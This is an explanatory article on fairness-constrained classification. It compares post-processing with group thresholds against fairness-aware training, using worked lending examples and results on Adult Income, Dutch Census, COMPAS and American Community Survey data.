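Zeng and colleagues derive the best rule for a lender that knows applicants' groups in its past data but may not use them when deciding. Such a lender has to estimate from the features how likely each applicant is to belong to each group. It accepts if

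2 × P(repays) − 1 + m × [P(group 1 and repays) / s₁ − P(group 0 and repays) / s₀] > 0

All three probabilities are for someone with the applicant's features. The threshold now varies from person to person. Of two people with the same chance of repaying, the one whose features are more typical of repayers in group 1 has the lower threshold. This lender's frontier is never better than that of a lender that knows the groups, because the second lender could ignore group membership and use the same rule.

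### One model's frontier and the best possible one

In the worked example, the lender knew the true probabilities, so no classifier using the same features could do better than the frontier. Wilms and Heitz point out that, for given aims and a given fairness measure, this frontier depends only on how the probabilities are distributed within each group. The training method does not affect it, and the table of bands was enough to draw it without any information about incomes or payment histories.

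A real model has its own frontier, made up of the best results that thresholds on its score can achieve. This frontier can be worse even if the model is just as accurate at a threshold of one half. Suppose a second model can't distinguish between group 1's 0.45 and 0.3 bands and gives all 400 people in them the average score of 0.375. At a threshold of one half, both models refuse all 400, so they make identical decisions.

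The two models' results diverge as soon as the lender tries to narrow the gap. The second model doesn't separate out the 200 applicants whose acceptance would add the least error. Accepting people from the combined band is worthwhile only once the penalty reaches 0.13, so the lender begins by refusing people in group 0's 0.6 band.

| Permitted gap | Lowest error with the true probabilities | Lowest error with the second model |
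|---|---|---|
| 0.289 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 0.1 | 25.3% | 26.3% |
| 0.058 | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| 0 | 26.1% | 27.6% |

With the second model, closing the gap raises error by 3.1 percentage points, about twice the true figure of 1.6. A researcher who had only this model might conclude that fairness required a large increase in error in this population, when half of the increase came from the model. Comparing the two models' error rates at a threshold of one half would not reveal the problem.

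Cruz and Hardt's published curve for post-processing comes from applying different thresholds to a single model, while their curves for other methods join the best results from as many as 50 separately trained models. A single model's frontier is close to the best possible one if the model's scores are close to the true probabilities.

A lender can also build the group thresholds into the training data, as Zeng and colleagues do, by changing how often each kind of record appears. If a group's threshold should be H, they multiply the frequency of its positive records by 1 − H and that of its negative records by H. For group 1 in the worked example, with a threshold of 0.4, the factors are 0.6 and 0.4. Among applicants with a 45% chance of repaying, the ratio of repayers to defaulters then becomes 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 to 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. Repayers are now the majority, so an ordinary model trained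 on the altered data would accept these applicants at a threshold of one half.

The same factors can instead serve as penalties for mistakes during training. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, changing the data, changing the penalties and setting thresholds after training all lead to the same frontier.

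## Whether fairness-aware training beats post-processing

Fairness-aware training and adjusting thresholds afterward are guaranteed to reach the same frontier only in theory. Real lenders have limited data and imperfect models, and many researchers have assumed that adjusting thresholds gives worse results under these conditions. According to Cruz and Hardt, the 2016 method prompted hundreds of papers that claimed to improve on it.

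Agarwal and colleagues object that post-processing requires each new applicant's group, which the lender may not know, and does not always find the most accurate fair classifier. The second problem can arise because a model trained only for accuracy may leave out a feature that becomes useful once the groups' true positive rates have to match, and no threshold can recover information missing from the score. Fairness-aware training, which builds the constraint into the learning algorithm, is meant to avoid both problems.

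### Retraining at changing prices

The algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018 turns fair classification into a series of ordinary training runs. They describe it as a game in which one player sets a penalty for violating each fairness limit, and the other trains a model to minimize error plus the total penalty.

For equal opportunity with two groups, the prices combine into the single penalty m from the previous section. The lender applies it by changing how much each past borrower counts in training:

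weight of a repayer in the disadvantaged group = 1 + m/s

weight of a repayer in the other group = 1 − m/s

weight of a defaulter in either group = 1

As before, s is the share of all borrowers who are repayers in the group. For the larger lender in the previous section, a penalty of 0.05 gives each repayer a weight of 1.26 in group 1 and 0.83 in group 0. Any learning algorithm that accepts weights can do the training, including logistic regression and boosted decision trees.

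The game runs as follows:

1. Train a model at prices that favour neither group.
2. Measure each group's true positive rate on the training data. Raise the price of every limit the model exceeds, and lower the others.
3. Convert the new prices into weights and retrain.
4. Repeat, keeping every model, until neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its average choice.

The result is a randomized classifier, which draws one of the saved models at random for each applicant. The larger lender's example shows why the models need to be averaged. Suppose the lender permits a gap of 0.1. When the penalty is below 0.043, the retrained model refuses applicants in group 1 who have a 45% chance of repaying, and the gap is 0.289. When the penalty is slightly higher, the model accepts them all and the gap falls to 0.058. No single model has a gap of 0.1, so the penalty keeps moving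 back and forth across 0.043. About 82% of the saved models accept these applicants, so each applicant has an 82% chance of a loan. The linear program for thresholds led to the same rule.

A researcher traces a frontier by repeating the game with different limits. Agarwal and colleagues used limits from 0.001 to 0.1, and on four datasets their results matched or beat post-processing, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

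The lender needs to know each past borrower's group to measure the rates and set the weights. The saved models can then use only the other features, so the lender doesn't need to know a new applicant's group. This is a practical and legal advantage, though it doesn't improve the frontier.

Zeng and colleagues showed that post-processing can also work without the applicant's group if the lender has the applicant's features. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* presents a training method and a post-processing method that both do this. Both approach the best possible frontier as the data grow. A lender that buys only a finished score can't use either method.

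Agarwal and colleagues prove that their classifier's error approaches that of the best fair classifier of the chosen model type. The remaining violation of equal opportunity typically halves when the number of repayers in each group quadruples, so the guarantee is weakest for groups with few repayers. The guarantee also requires each retraining to find the best model for its example weights, which practical learning algorithms only approximate.

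A lender that wants to avoid random decisions can try a grid of penalties and keep the single model with the best combination of error and disparity. Equal opportunity requires a search over one number with two groups and three numbers with four groups. Equalized odds with four groups requires a search over six, which Agarwal and colleagues think takes too much computation.

### A population where correction fails

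In 2017, Woodworth, Srebro and colleagues constructed a population in which post-processing does no better than guessing. In a version with 2,000 loan applicants, half would repay. Group 1 contains 95% of the repayers and 5% of the defaulters. In both groups, 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters have a steady income, which makes income almost as informative as group membership.

| Group | Steady income | Would repay | Would default | Chance of repaying |
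|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 855 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 1 | No | 95 | 45 | 67.9% |
| 0 | Yes | 45 | 95 | 32.1% |
| 0 | No | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

A model that outputs only the more likely outcome accepts everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Its error rate is 5%, but its true positive rate is 100% in group 1 and 0% in group 0. It does not use income, because income never changes which outcome is more likely.

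The lender then tries to correct these decisions. The model's output contains no information about an applicant except the group, so the only way to equalize the true positive rates is to accept the same random share of each group, which raises the error rate to 50%. Accepting everyone with a steady income would give both groups a true positive rate of 90%, with an error rate of 10%. Woodworth, Srebro and colleagues designed the example for equalized odds, but these error rates are the same for equal opportunity.

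The 2016 proof that post-processing is optimal requires the score to be the true probability, but this model outputs only a yes or no. With the probabilities in the table, the lender could set a threshold of 90% for group 1 and 30% for group 0. These thresholds would accept exactly the people with a steady income, so post-processing would produce the best fair rule.

Whether a model learns probabilities depends partly on its loss function, which determines how training penalizes mistakes. Minimizing the number of mistakes doesn't reward a model for distinguishing a 68% chance from a 99% chance. In this example, neither does the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. Squared loss is lowest when the score equals the true probability, so a sufficiently flexible model trained with it on enough data would learn the four values in the table.

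Post-processing can fail even with squared loss if the model is too simple. Suppose the lender uses a linear model limited to one feature. Group membership is the better predictor, so the trained model uses it and gives everyone in a group the same score. Correction again leaves only a constant prediction, with a squared loss of 0.25. A model that used income instead would satisfy equalized odds with a squared loss of 0.09. A real lender could face a milder version of this problem if it limits its model to a few features so that the model is easier to explain.

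Srebro and colleagues conclude that the fairness constraint has to be applied during training, but they do not recommend training alone, because they found that minimizing error on the training data under this constraint uses the data inefficiently. Their procedure trains a nearly fair model on half of the data and corrects it on the other half. They also proved that the training step is computationally intractable in general, and proposed a looser constraint that makes it feasible for linear models.

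### Unequal tolerances and unequal models

The counterexample shows that post-processing can fail, but finding out how often it fails on real data takes experiments. Cruz and Hardt argue that two common errors made earlier comparisons unreliable.

One mistake is to compare methods at different tolerances. Fairness-aware training usually leaves some gap, while researchers typically use post-processing to remove it entirely. In the larger lender's example, post-processing and a rival method both have an error rate of 25.5% when each leaves a gap of 0.058. The rival seems better only when it is compared with exact post-processing, which removes the gap and has an error rate of 26.1%.

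The other error is to compare methods that start from models of different quality. If a researcher post-processes the coarser of the two models in the previous section, the error rate at a gap of 0.058 is 26.8%. The rival method then seems better by 1.3 percentage points, but its advantage comes from a more informative score, and post-processing that score would do just as well.

Cruz and Hardt correct for this by "unprocessing" each model trained for fairness. They take the model's scores and set each group's threshold to minimize error, with no limit on disparity. This recovers the unconstrained classifier implicit in the scores, which in the example would have an error rate of 24.5% and a gap of 0.289. The researcher can then compare models without any constraint, or post-process the same scores to keep disparity within the level the original model achieved.

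### The test on 11,000 models

For each prediction task, Cruz and Hardt trained 50 models with each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, varying the settings at random. The learning algorithms were gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression.

| Fairness method | What it does | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Trains for accuracy only | 4 |
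| Learned fair representations | Re-encodes the data to hide the group | 4 |
| Correlation remover | Removes features' correlation with the group | 4 |
| Reductions algorithm | Retrains at changing prices | 4 |
| Grid-search reduction | Tries a grid of penalties | 3 |
| FairGBM | Adds the constraint to gradient boosting | 1 |

Five of the six datasets came from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. Their tasks were to predict income, employment, commuting time, public health insurance and whether someone had moved. Cruz and Hardt ran each of these tasks with four racial groups and again with only the two largest, white and Black. The sixth dataset, on medical expenses, brought the total to 11 scenarios and 11,000 models.

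In each scenario they unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the most accurate one without regard to fairness, and post-processed its scores to a range of tolerances. The frontier this produced matched or beat every other model in all 11 scenarios, within 95% confidence intervals. Among the fairness methods, the reductions algorithm and FairGBM came closest to this frontier, while learned fair representations reduced disparity but lost much accuracy.

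This is strong evidence that good scores and group thresholds are enough on large tables of census data, where Cruz and Hardt also expect gradient boosting to come close to the true probabilities. Models trained with and without the fairness constraint also produced largely interchangeable scores. On the income task, unprocessing gave models trained with the reductions algorithm or FairGBM similar accuracy and disparity to ordinary models. The constraint seems to have mainly changed the thresholds these models used for acceptance.

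With four racial groups, fairness methods still produced the most accurate model on three of the five census tasks. The correlation remover did so on two and the grid-search reduction on one, while an ordinary model was most accurate on the other two. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to the fairness methods happening to produce more accurate scores. A lender following their advice should therefore include fairness-aware models among the candidates, then set thresholds on whichever model is most accurate.

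Choosing a model by accuracy alone could also go wrong, as it might with the previous section's two equally accurate models. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that in specially constructed cases a model's rank can change as the tolerance tightens, but they saw no such change in their experiments.

On the income task, the most accurate model had an equalized-odds violation of 0.38 with four racial groups and 0.16 with two. With two groups, the violation was already below 0.1 on the other four census tasks and below 0.01 on two of them. There was almost nothing to correct in those cases, so it was hard to tell a good method from a bad one.

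Cruz and Hardt measured equalized odds in all their experiments, so they did not directly test equal opportunity, though the theory behind their result also covers it. They also let post-processing use each person's race when making decisions, so their result is of little use to a lender that is forbidden to use race.

Post-processing was far faster than the two reduction methods. Once a model had scored the data, finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds. The reduction methods took ten to a hundred times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting, because they retrain the model repeatedly.

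### Small samples

The medical dataset had 49,075 people, less than a tenth as many as the smallest census dataset, and its confidence intervals were the widest. Cruz and Hardt point out that the predictions of a model trained on fewer people may be further from the true probabilities, and they call for research on when post-processing stops being optimal.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's group thresholds in eight evaluations. In one, which had only 395 students, the thresholds were meant to equalize the rates at which a model predicted a positive outcome for male and female students. But with a random forest, the gap between these rates grew from 0.235 to 0.363.

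The cause was that Narla had set the thresholds using the forest's training records. The forest had memorized these, reaching 100% accuracy, so its scores for those students were a poor guide to its scores for new ones. When Narla held out a quarter of the training records to set the thresholds, the gap fell to 0.007. Holding out records also turned a failure into a success for a random forest on medical data. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, which memorize less, it made the improvement smaller on both datasets.

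Small groups caused other apparent failures. Narla's COMPAS test sample contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced gradient boosting's equalized-odds violation before correction from 1.0, the maximum, to 0.296. Across all eight evaluations, thresholds narrowed the gap in acceptance rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2, and in 13 of the 14 once Narla excluded the smallest groups.

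Thresholds also widened the gap in three of the four cases where it had started below 0.05. In one of these, a model of agricultural loans, the gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031. When the gap is this small to begin with, errors in estimating the thresholds can easily exceed it.

Narla did not test fairness-aware training, so these failures do not show that it would have done better. The reductions algorithm would also have trouble with a model that memorizes its training data. The algorithm measures fairness violations on that data, where memorization hides the gap between groups, so it would not raise the penalty for violations.

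### Images and adjustment after training

A lender may want to change its tolerance for disparity after deployment, for example because a regulator has tightened the rules. Most fairness-aware training would then require training a new model. Several methods are designed to match the results of such training while keeping the trade-off adjustable or leaving the original model unchanged.

One post-processing method learns a correction to add to an existing model's predictions. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares this method with adversarial debiasing, which penalizes a model during training whenever a second model can guess people's group from its predictions. The two methods had nearly identical trade-offs between error and disparity on Adult Income, COMPAS and a German credit dataset.

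Sakata and Fukuchi's *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, published in June 2026, instead prepares the model during training for thresholds that will be set later. Suppose closing the gap completely requires a threshold of 40% for one group. The lender then accepts people in that group with a 40% to 50% chance of repaying, although each is more likely to default than to repay. As the lender allows a larger gap, the threshold rises and the people nearest 40% are refused first. Refusing someone with a 41% chance of repaying raises the probability of a correct decision from 41% to 59%, but refusing someone with a 49% chance raises it only from 49% to 51%.

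A small relaxation therefore recovers more accuracy if many people's scores lie close to the fairest threshold. Sakata and Fukuchi train a neural network to move scores in this range towards that threshold, while a second part of the training objective rewards accurate prediction. They then set group thresholds in the usual way.

They tested the method on two sets of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace, and on Adult Income and COMPAS. The photograph tasks were to predict whether people had labelled a face attractive and whether the person was at least 30, with gender as the protected attribute. They compared five methods at ten trade-off settings each, averaging over five runs. EPO and FairBiNN are fairness-aware training methods that need a separate model for each setting. YOTO trains one network that takes the desired trade-off as an input.

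The table shows each method's hypervolume, the area between its best results and a reference point with low accuracy and high disparity. A higher hypervolume is better.

| Dataset | New method | Plain post-processing | YOTO | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.820 | 0.726 | 0.607 | 0.773 | 0.692 |
| UTKFace | 0.858 | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.846 | 0.888 |
| Adult Income | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.649 | 0.724 | 0.755 |
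| COMPAS | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.644 | 0.819 | 0.841 |

The new method beat plain post-processing on all four datasets, though the difference on Adult Income was small. Plain post-processing also lost to at least one fairness-aware training method on both photo datasets and on COMPAS. Cruz and Hardt could not rule out this kind of result because they did not test images. The COMPAS scores varied so much between runs that the ranking on that dataset is uncertain.

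However, the hypervolume is unaffected by a method's poor results. Sakata and Fukuchi also calculated an area that grows when some settings produce low accuracy and high disparity. By that measure, plain post-processing was better than EPO and FairBiNN on every dataset. Fairness-aware training could achieve high accuracy with low disparity at some settings, but it was less reliable across all ten.

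The comparison also does not show why training did better on the photographs. Sakata and Fukuchi did not unprocess the rival models, so EPO and FairBiNN may have learned better scores, and post-processing could have applied thresholds to those scores. They also trained with a loss function that gives extra weight to difficult cases, which can pull scores away from the true probabilities. This may have hurt plain post-processing more than the other methods.

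All these experiments measured gaps in acceptance rates. Sakata and Fukuchi show that their analysis and threshold formulas extend to equal opportunity, but they did not test that version, and the method does not yet cover equalized odds.

Training the new method took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long as training a model for plain post-processing. On CelebA, it took about 50 minutes, compared with 30. Finding thresholds for all ten trade-off settings then took about 0.05 seconds, whereas FairBiNN needed another 37 minutes of training for each setting.

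## Comparing frontiers on Adult Income, Dutch Census and newer data

The amount of error that equal opportunity adds depends on the population as well as the method. Most published frontiers come from a few public datasets, of which Adult Income is the most popular. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) found in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that 118 of the 558 fairness papers they surveyed used it. Dutch Census is a useful contrast because its groups are the same size and positive outcomes are twice as common as in Adult Income.

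### The two census datasets

Adult Income comes from the US Current Population Survey of March 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Dutch Census is from 2001, and the task is to predict whether a person has a prestigious occupation. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes both datasets in detail.

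| | Adult Income | Dutch Census |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48,842 | 60,420 |
| Men | 32,650 | 30,147 |
| Women | 16,192 | 30,273 |
| Base rate, men | 30.4% | 62.6% |
| Base rate, women | 10.9% | 32.7% |
| Base rate, everyone | 23.9% | 47.6% |

Some papers give 45,222 as the size of Adult because they drop the 3,620 people with missing values. In that version the overall base rate is slightly higher, at 24.8%.

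The discrepancy is much larger for Dutch Census, for which some sources give 189,725 records. That is the number of people in the full sample, according to *The Dutch Virtual Census of 2001* (2014), a catalogue entry from the census data archive IPUMS. The Netherlands compiled its 2001 census from existing registers and surveys, so some variables are missing for many people. Statistics Netherlands' *Volkstelling 2001 public use files* (2018) therefore contains only an anonymized sample of people with complete records. To turn this sample into a prediction task, researchers removed minors, people with unknown occupations and people in several middle-status occupations. That left 60,420 people, about a third of the sample.

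This filtering affects how we interpret the results because it partly created the nearly even split between prestigious and other occupations, and it removed the people in the middle, who were probably among the hardest to classify.

### Why frontiers differ in height and slope

A frontier begins at the Bayes-optimal classifier, whose error depends on how uncertain the outcomes are. If someone has a 70% chance of a positive outcome, even the best decision about them is wrong 30% of the time. The lowest possible error is the average of these unavoidable risks:

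lowest error = average of the smaller of p and 1 − p

*FACT* (2020), a paper on diagnosing fairness trade-offs, estimates the lowest error on Adult at about 12%, based on the many models researchers have tried. Refusing everyone gives an error rate of 24% and satisfies equal opportunity exactly, so full equal opportunity can't add more than about 12 points of error. On Dutch Census, refusing everyone gives an error rate of 48%, so the frontier could be much higher.

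The starting gap depends on where each group's probabilities lie relative to one half. To see the effect of base rates alone, we can return to one of Hardt and colleagues' imaginary lenders. Its relevant measure averaged +1 among people with positive outcomes and −1 among the rest, with the same random variation in both groups. If men and women in both datasets had such a measure, with a standard deviation of 1, its AUC within each sex would be 0.92. The next table combines this invented measure with the real group sizes and base rates.

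| Illustrative result | Adult's base rates | Dutch base rates |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error without a constraint | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| True positive rate, men | 72% | 90% |
| True positive rate, women | 48% | 74% |
| Disparity | 24 points | 16 points |
| Lowest error with equal opportunity | 12.4% | 15.8% |
| Lowest error with demographic parity | 14.7% | 20.6% |

The gap in base rates is 19 points in Adult and 30 in Dutch Census, yet Adult has the larger disparity in true positive rates. One reason is that men's odds of a positive outcome are about three and a half times women's in both datasets, so the groups are about equally far apart in log-odds, the scale relevant to the classifier. In Adult, a threshold of one half also rejects about half of the women with positive outcomes. In Dutch Census, it rejects a smaller share of them because it falls lower in their score distribution.

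Closing the smaller Dutch gap nevertheless adds almost twice as much error. An approximation shows why. Suppose a lender lowers one group's threshold below one half, where each further step adds more error than the last. If the group's probabilities near the threshold are spread evenly,

added error ≈ 4 × group's share of the population × (base rate)² × (rise in true positive rate)² / density

The density measures how concentrated the group's members are near the threshold. It equals 1 if 2% of them have probabilities between 49% and 51%, and 2 if 4% do. Doubling the density halves the added error, because the lender can reach enough people to close the gap without moving the threshold as far from one half. The added error quadruples if the gap doubles.

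Women's share of the population and their base rate explain most of the difference between the datasets. In Adult, women are a third of the population and have a base rate of 11%, so raising their true positive rate by ten points means correctly accepting another 0.4% of the population. In Dutch Census, where they are half the population and have a base rate of 33%, it means correctly accepting another 1.6%. The lender has to lower its threshold further below one half to find that many. The Dutch example has more than twice the density of women near the threshold, but this only partly offsets the larger number needed.

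The illustration assumes that the measure is equally informative for men and women, and its results are very sensitive to this assumption. With Adult's base rates, the starting gap would rise from 24 points to 46 if the AUC for women were 0.86, and fall to 6 if that AUC were 0.96. Two datasets with identical base rates could therefore have very different frontiers.

### Unequal base rates under the two criteria

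Demographic parity adds far more error than equal opportunity in both columns of the table. Demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor when base rates differ, so some of the added error would remain no matter how well the lender could predict.

We can calculate the minimum number of mistakes. A group's acceptance rate can differ from its base rate only if the classifier makes mistakes in that group, and the difference can't exceed the group's error rate. If both groups have the same acceptance rate, these differences add up to at least the gap in base rates. The population's error is lowest when all the mistakes are in the smaller group, so

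error under demographic parity ≥ smaller group's share × gap in base rates

Under demographic parity, the error rate is at least 6.4% on Adult and 14.9% on Dutch Census, no matter how good the features are. Equal opportunity has no such minimum, because it allows the perfect predictor. Under equal opportunity, different base rates add error only when the features can't predict the outcome perfectly.

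The same reasoning explains a weakness in one of the frontiers that *FACT* drew for equalized odds on Adult. This "model-agnostic" frontier is meant to hold for any classifier and ignores how uncertain the outcomes are. Equalized odds also permits the perfect classifier, so such a frontier can't rule out zero error at zero disparity. *FACT* advises reading the curve relative to the estimated 12% and adds a "model-specific" frontier, limited to decisions that can be derived from one trained classifier.

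*Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) compared the model-agnostic and model-specific curves with results from actual models on Adult. It described both curves as overly conservative and the model-agnostic one as completely uninformative. It also noted that the trained model's trade-off may not lie on the model-specific curve.

### The four-dataset experiment of 2018

Agarwal and colleagues tested their reductions algorithm, which retrains a model at changing penalties, on four datasets.

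| Dataset | People | Outcome to predict | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Gender, and gender with race |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race |
| Dutch Census | 60,420 | Prestigious occupation | Gender |

The comparison used a random 75% of each dataset for training and the remaining 25% for testing. Logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees were trained at tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1, and their error and disparity were measured on the test data. All methods could use the protected attribute as a feature.

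On every dataset, error varied much less than disparity, and almost all the methods removed much or all of the disparity with little effect on accuracy. The main exception was Dutch Census, where error rose the most relative to its starting level. In the illustrative table, error also rises more at the Dutch base rates than at Adult's. With equal opportunity, it rises by 5% of its starting level at Adult's base rates and by 7% at the Dutch ones. With demographic parity, the increases are about 24% and 40%. Base rates and group sizes alone could therefore explain the direction of the Dutch result, though the experiment was not designed to isolate them.

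The older methods had different weaknesses. Relabelling, which changes some training outcomes near the decision boundary, often gave results that another method dominated. Reweighting, which changes how much each training record counts, reached the frontier but often left a large disparity. The version of post-processing that aims for exact equality brought disparity statistically close to zero, but sometimes with more error than the reductions algorithm at a similar level of disparity.

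The experiment covered demographic parity and equalized odds, but not equal opportunity. Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity, so its curve on the Dutch data gives an upper bound on the lowest error under equal opportunity at the same level of disparity, but the demographic parity curve does not.

*Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) later measured equal opportunity directly on two of these datasets, tracing frontiers for linear models on Adult by gender and on COMPAS by sex and by race. For COMPAS by race, it found almost no trade-off between error and the equal opportunity difference. The trade-off may not be as small for actual reoffending, because the COMPAS data record arrests, which may miss offences more often in one group than in another.

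### Estimating the best possible frontier

All these curves come from particular models, so they can't show how much of the added error better training would avoid. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, published in November 2026, tries to estimate the best possible frontier directly. Its method needs only each person's group and probability of a positive outcome (the "soft label"), without using the features or training a new classifier.

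The method works as follows:

1. Split the people into two sets. Use the first to estimate the share of the population that belongs to each group and has a positive outcome.
2. Choose a penalty on disparity and calculate the group thresholds from it, with the formula given earlier.
3. Apply the thresholds to the second set and estimate error and disparity from the probabilities.
4. Change the penalty by bisection and repeat until the disparity is within the chosen tolerance. Each penalty adds a point to the curve.

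The third step replaces recorded outcomes with expected ones, counting 1 − p of a mistake for each person accepted and p for each person refused. Each group's true positive rate is

sum of p over the accepted members / sum of p over all members

Suppose a group has four members whose probabilities of a positive outcome are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The expected number of mistakes is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, for an error rate of 25%. The estimated true positive rate is 1.5 / 2, or 75%. Because these estimates use probabilities, they don't depend on which of the four happened to have positive outcomes.

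With true probabilities, the estimates approach the correct values as the number of people grows, but the formal guarantee is loose. It requires about 860,000 people in the second set alone, many times the size of Adult, to ensure with 95% confidence that the estimated error rate is within one percentage point of the correct value. This is a worst-case figure, and ordinary sampling error would be far smaller. The guarantee also applies only to a penalty fixed in advance, whereas the penalties used in bisection depend on the data. The paper acknowledges this and suggests a fixed grid of penalties as one remedy.

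The researchers used simulated data with known probabilities, a set of photographs each labelled by about 50 people, and Adult Income. They compared their estimated frontier for equal opportunity with the reductions algorithm, a threshold-setting method called OxonFair and a training penalty called Fairret. Averaged over five runs, the estimated frontier had lower error than every other method on all three datasets, and it varied least between runs. Many of the other methods also stayed above the estimated lowest error even when they were not required to reduce disparity, which the researchers suggest may be due to overfitting.

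The Adult result is the hardest to interpret. Nobody knows the true probabilities for the people in Adult, so the curve is based on the scores of a logistic regression model trained on the recorded outcomes. If the model is overconfident, the curve will be too low. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 people an 80% chance of high earnings, but only 600 of them are high earners. Accepting them all would produce 400 mistakes, but the estimate would be 200.

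The curve can also be too high. A model may give accurate average probabilities but fail to distinguish people whom a better model could tell apart, like the coarser of the two lending models discussed earlier. The Adult curve's position below the competing methods' results therefore doesn't show that it is the true limit, or that a better method could close the gap. Checking the logistic regression's probabilities against outcomes for new people would at least reveal overconfidence. The paper leaves noisy probabilities to future work.

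### Putting two frontiers on the same chart

Two frontiers are comparable only if their axes measure the same thing. Agarwal and colleagues measured each group's distance from the overall rate, so the gap that a given tolerance permits between groups depends on the groups' sizes. For demographic parity, their tolerance of 0.05 permits a gap of 7.5 percentage points between men and women in Adult and 10 points in Dutch Census. For equal opportunity, the same tolerance permits gaps of about 6 and 8 points, because most people with positive outcomes are men in both datasets.

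The groups have to match too. Agarwal and colleagues ran Adult once with gender alone and once with four groups defined by gender and race. Splitting the groups this way can only widen the largest gap or leave it unchanged. A frontier for linear models is also narrower in scope than the one in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, which is defined over every possible classifier.

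Disparity should be measured on the final decisions. Many training methods replace the constraint on decisions with a relaxed version that is easier to optimize. Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed that a model can satisfy such a constraint and still be unfair. For example, a method might equalize the average score of people with positive outcomes across two groups. If all such people in one group score 0.6, while half of those in the other score 0.9 and half score 0.3, both averages are 0.6. But at a threshold of 0.5, the true positive rates are 100% and 50%.

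The final measurements must also use data that played no part in choosing the models. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) plotted 1,500 candidate models on test data and discarded the dominated ones, so some models may have been kept partly because they got lucky on that data. If 1,500 models all had a true error rate of 15% and made independent mistakes on 12,000 people, the lowest measured error rate would be about 13.9%. Real models share many of their mistakes, so luck usually lowers the best measured rate by less than these 1.1 percentage points, but the whole increase in error from equal opportunity may also be less than that.

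Confidence intervals are necessary even for datasets of this size. A quarter of Adult contains about 12,200 people, but only about 440 are women who earn more than $50,000. If the true positive rate is 70% for both men and women, the 95% margin for the gap is about 4.6 percentage points. A quarter of Dutch Census contains about 2,500 women with prestigious occupations, and the margin is 2.2 points. A three-point gap could therefore be due to chance on Adult but a real difference on Dutch Census. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* builds confidence intervals around the whole trade-off, so a researcher can check whether a model's result is implausibly good for the data, within the expected range, or clearly improvable.

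Finally, datasets have different unavoidable errors, so the relevant measure is the rise in error above the best unconstrained model. Even then, how the datasets rank can depend on how we express that rise, as the illustrative results for equal opportunity show.

| Measure of the rise in error | Adult's base rates | Dutch base rates |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Share of the unconstrained error | 5% | 7% |
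| Share of the distance to refusing everybody | 5% | 3% |

Dutch Census looks worse on the first two measures and better on the last, because its features allow a much larger improvement over a rule that refuses everybody. Percentage points are the easiest to interpret because they give the number of extra mistakes per 100 people.

### From Adult to the American Community Survey

Fabris and colleagues question whether Adult is a suitable general test of fairness methods. Few real decisions resemble its task of predicting who earns more than $50,000. Respondents may have under-reported their income, about 7% of the records are incomplete, and reported capital gains are capped at $99,999 to protect people's identities. The data are also more than thirty years old, and the racial categories are outdated.

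The $50,000 cut-off also strongly affects both accuracy and fairness. A lower cut-off would raise the base rates of both sexes. In the illustration, with equally informative features, the added error was almost twice as large at the higher Dutch base rates, where the groups were also more equal in size. A method's apparent performance on Adult may therefore depend partly on a cut-off chosen in the 1990s.

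Fabris and colleagues point to newer census tasks that Ding and colleagues released in 2021. The tasks draw on the American Community Survey, and researchers can load them with the Folktables software package. Cruz and Hardt used five of them in their test of 11,000 models. The larger samples reduce uncertainty about small groups, and researchers can choose the year and state. But predicting income from a census form is still a very different task from deciding on a loan.

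Some of the latest work with these data predicts income without accepting or refusing anyone, so its frontiers don't show how error changes with the equal opportunity difference. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) predicts the incomes of full-time workers in 2018 and plots one group's prediction error against another's, using 10,001 different weightings of the groups to trace the curve. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) uses the 2018 records for California to predict the logarithm of income, and studies how accuracy changes as the groups' predicted incomes move closer together.

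*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) reports that difference for a yes-or-no income task from the survey, with two groups. It compares each method at only one setting, so the results are single points rather than frontiers.

| Method | Error | Equal opportunity difference | Gap in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 21% | 0.14 | 0.05 |
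| META | 21% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| LPP, aimed at error rates | 22% | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| LPP, aimed at acceptance rates | 22% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| The paper's new method | 25% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| MFOpt | 26% | 0.09 | 0.06 |

META and both versions of LPP removed at least ten points of disparity while adding at most about one point of error. Accuracy varied by about a point between runs, so the increase in error is hard to distinguish from zero. Most of the 2018 datasets also had shallow frontiers, but these results come from newer data and a direct measure of equal opportunity.

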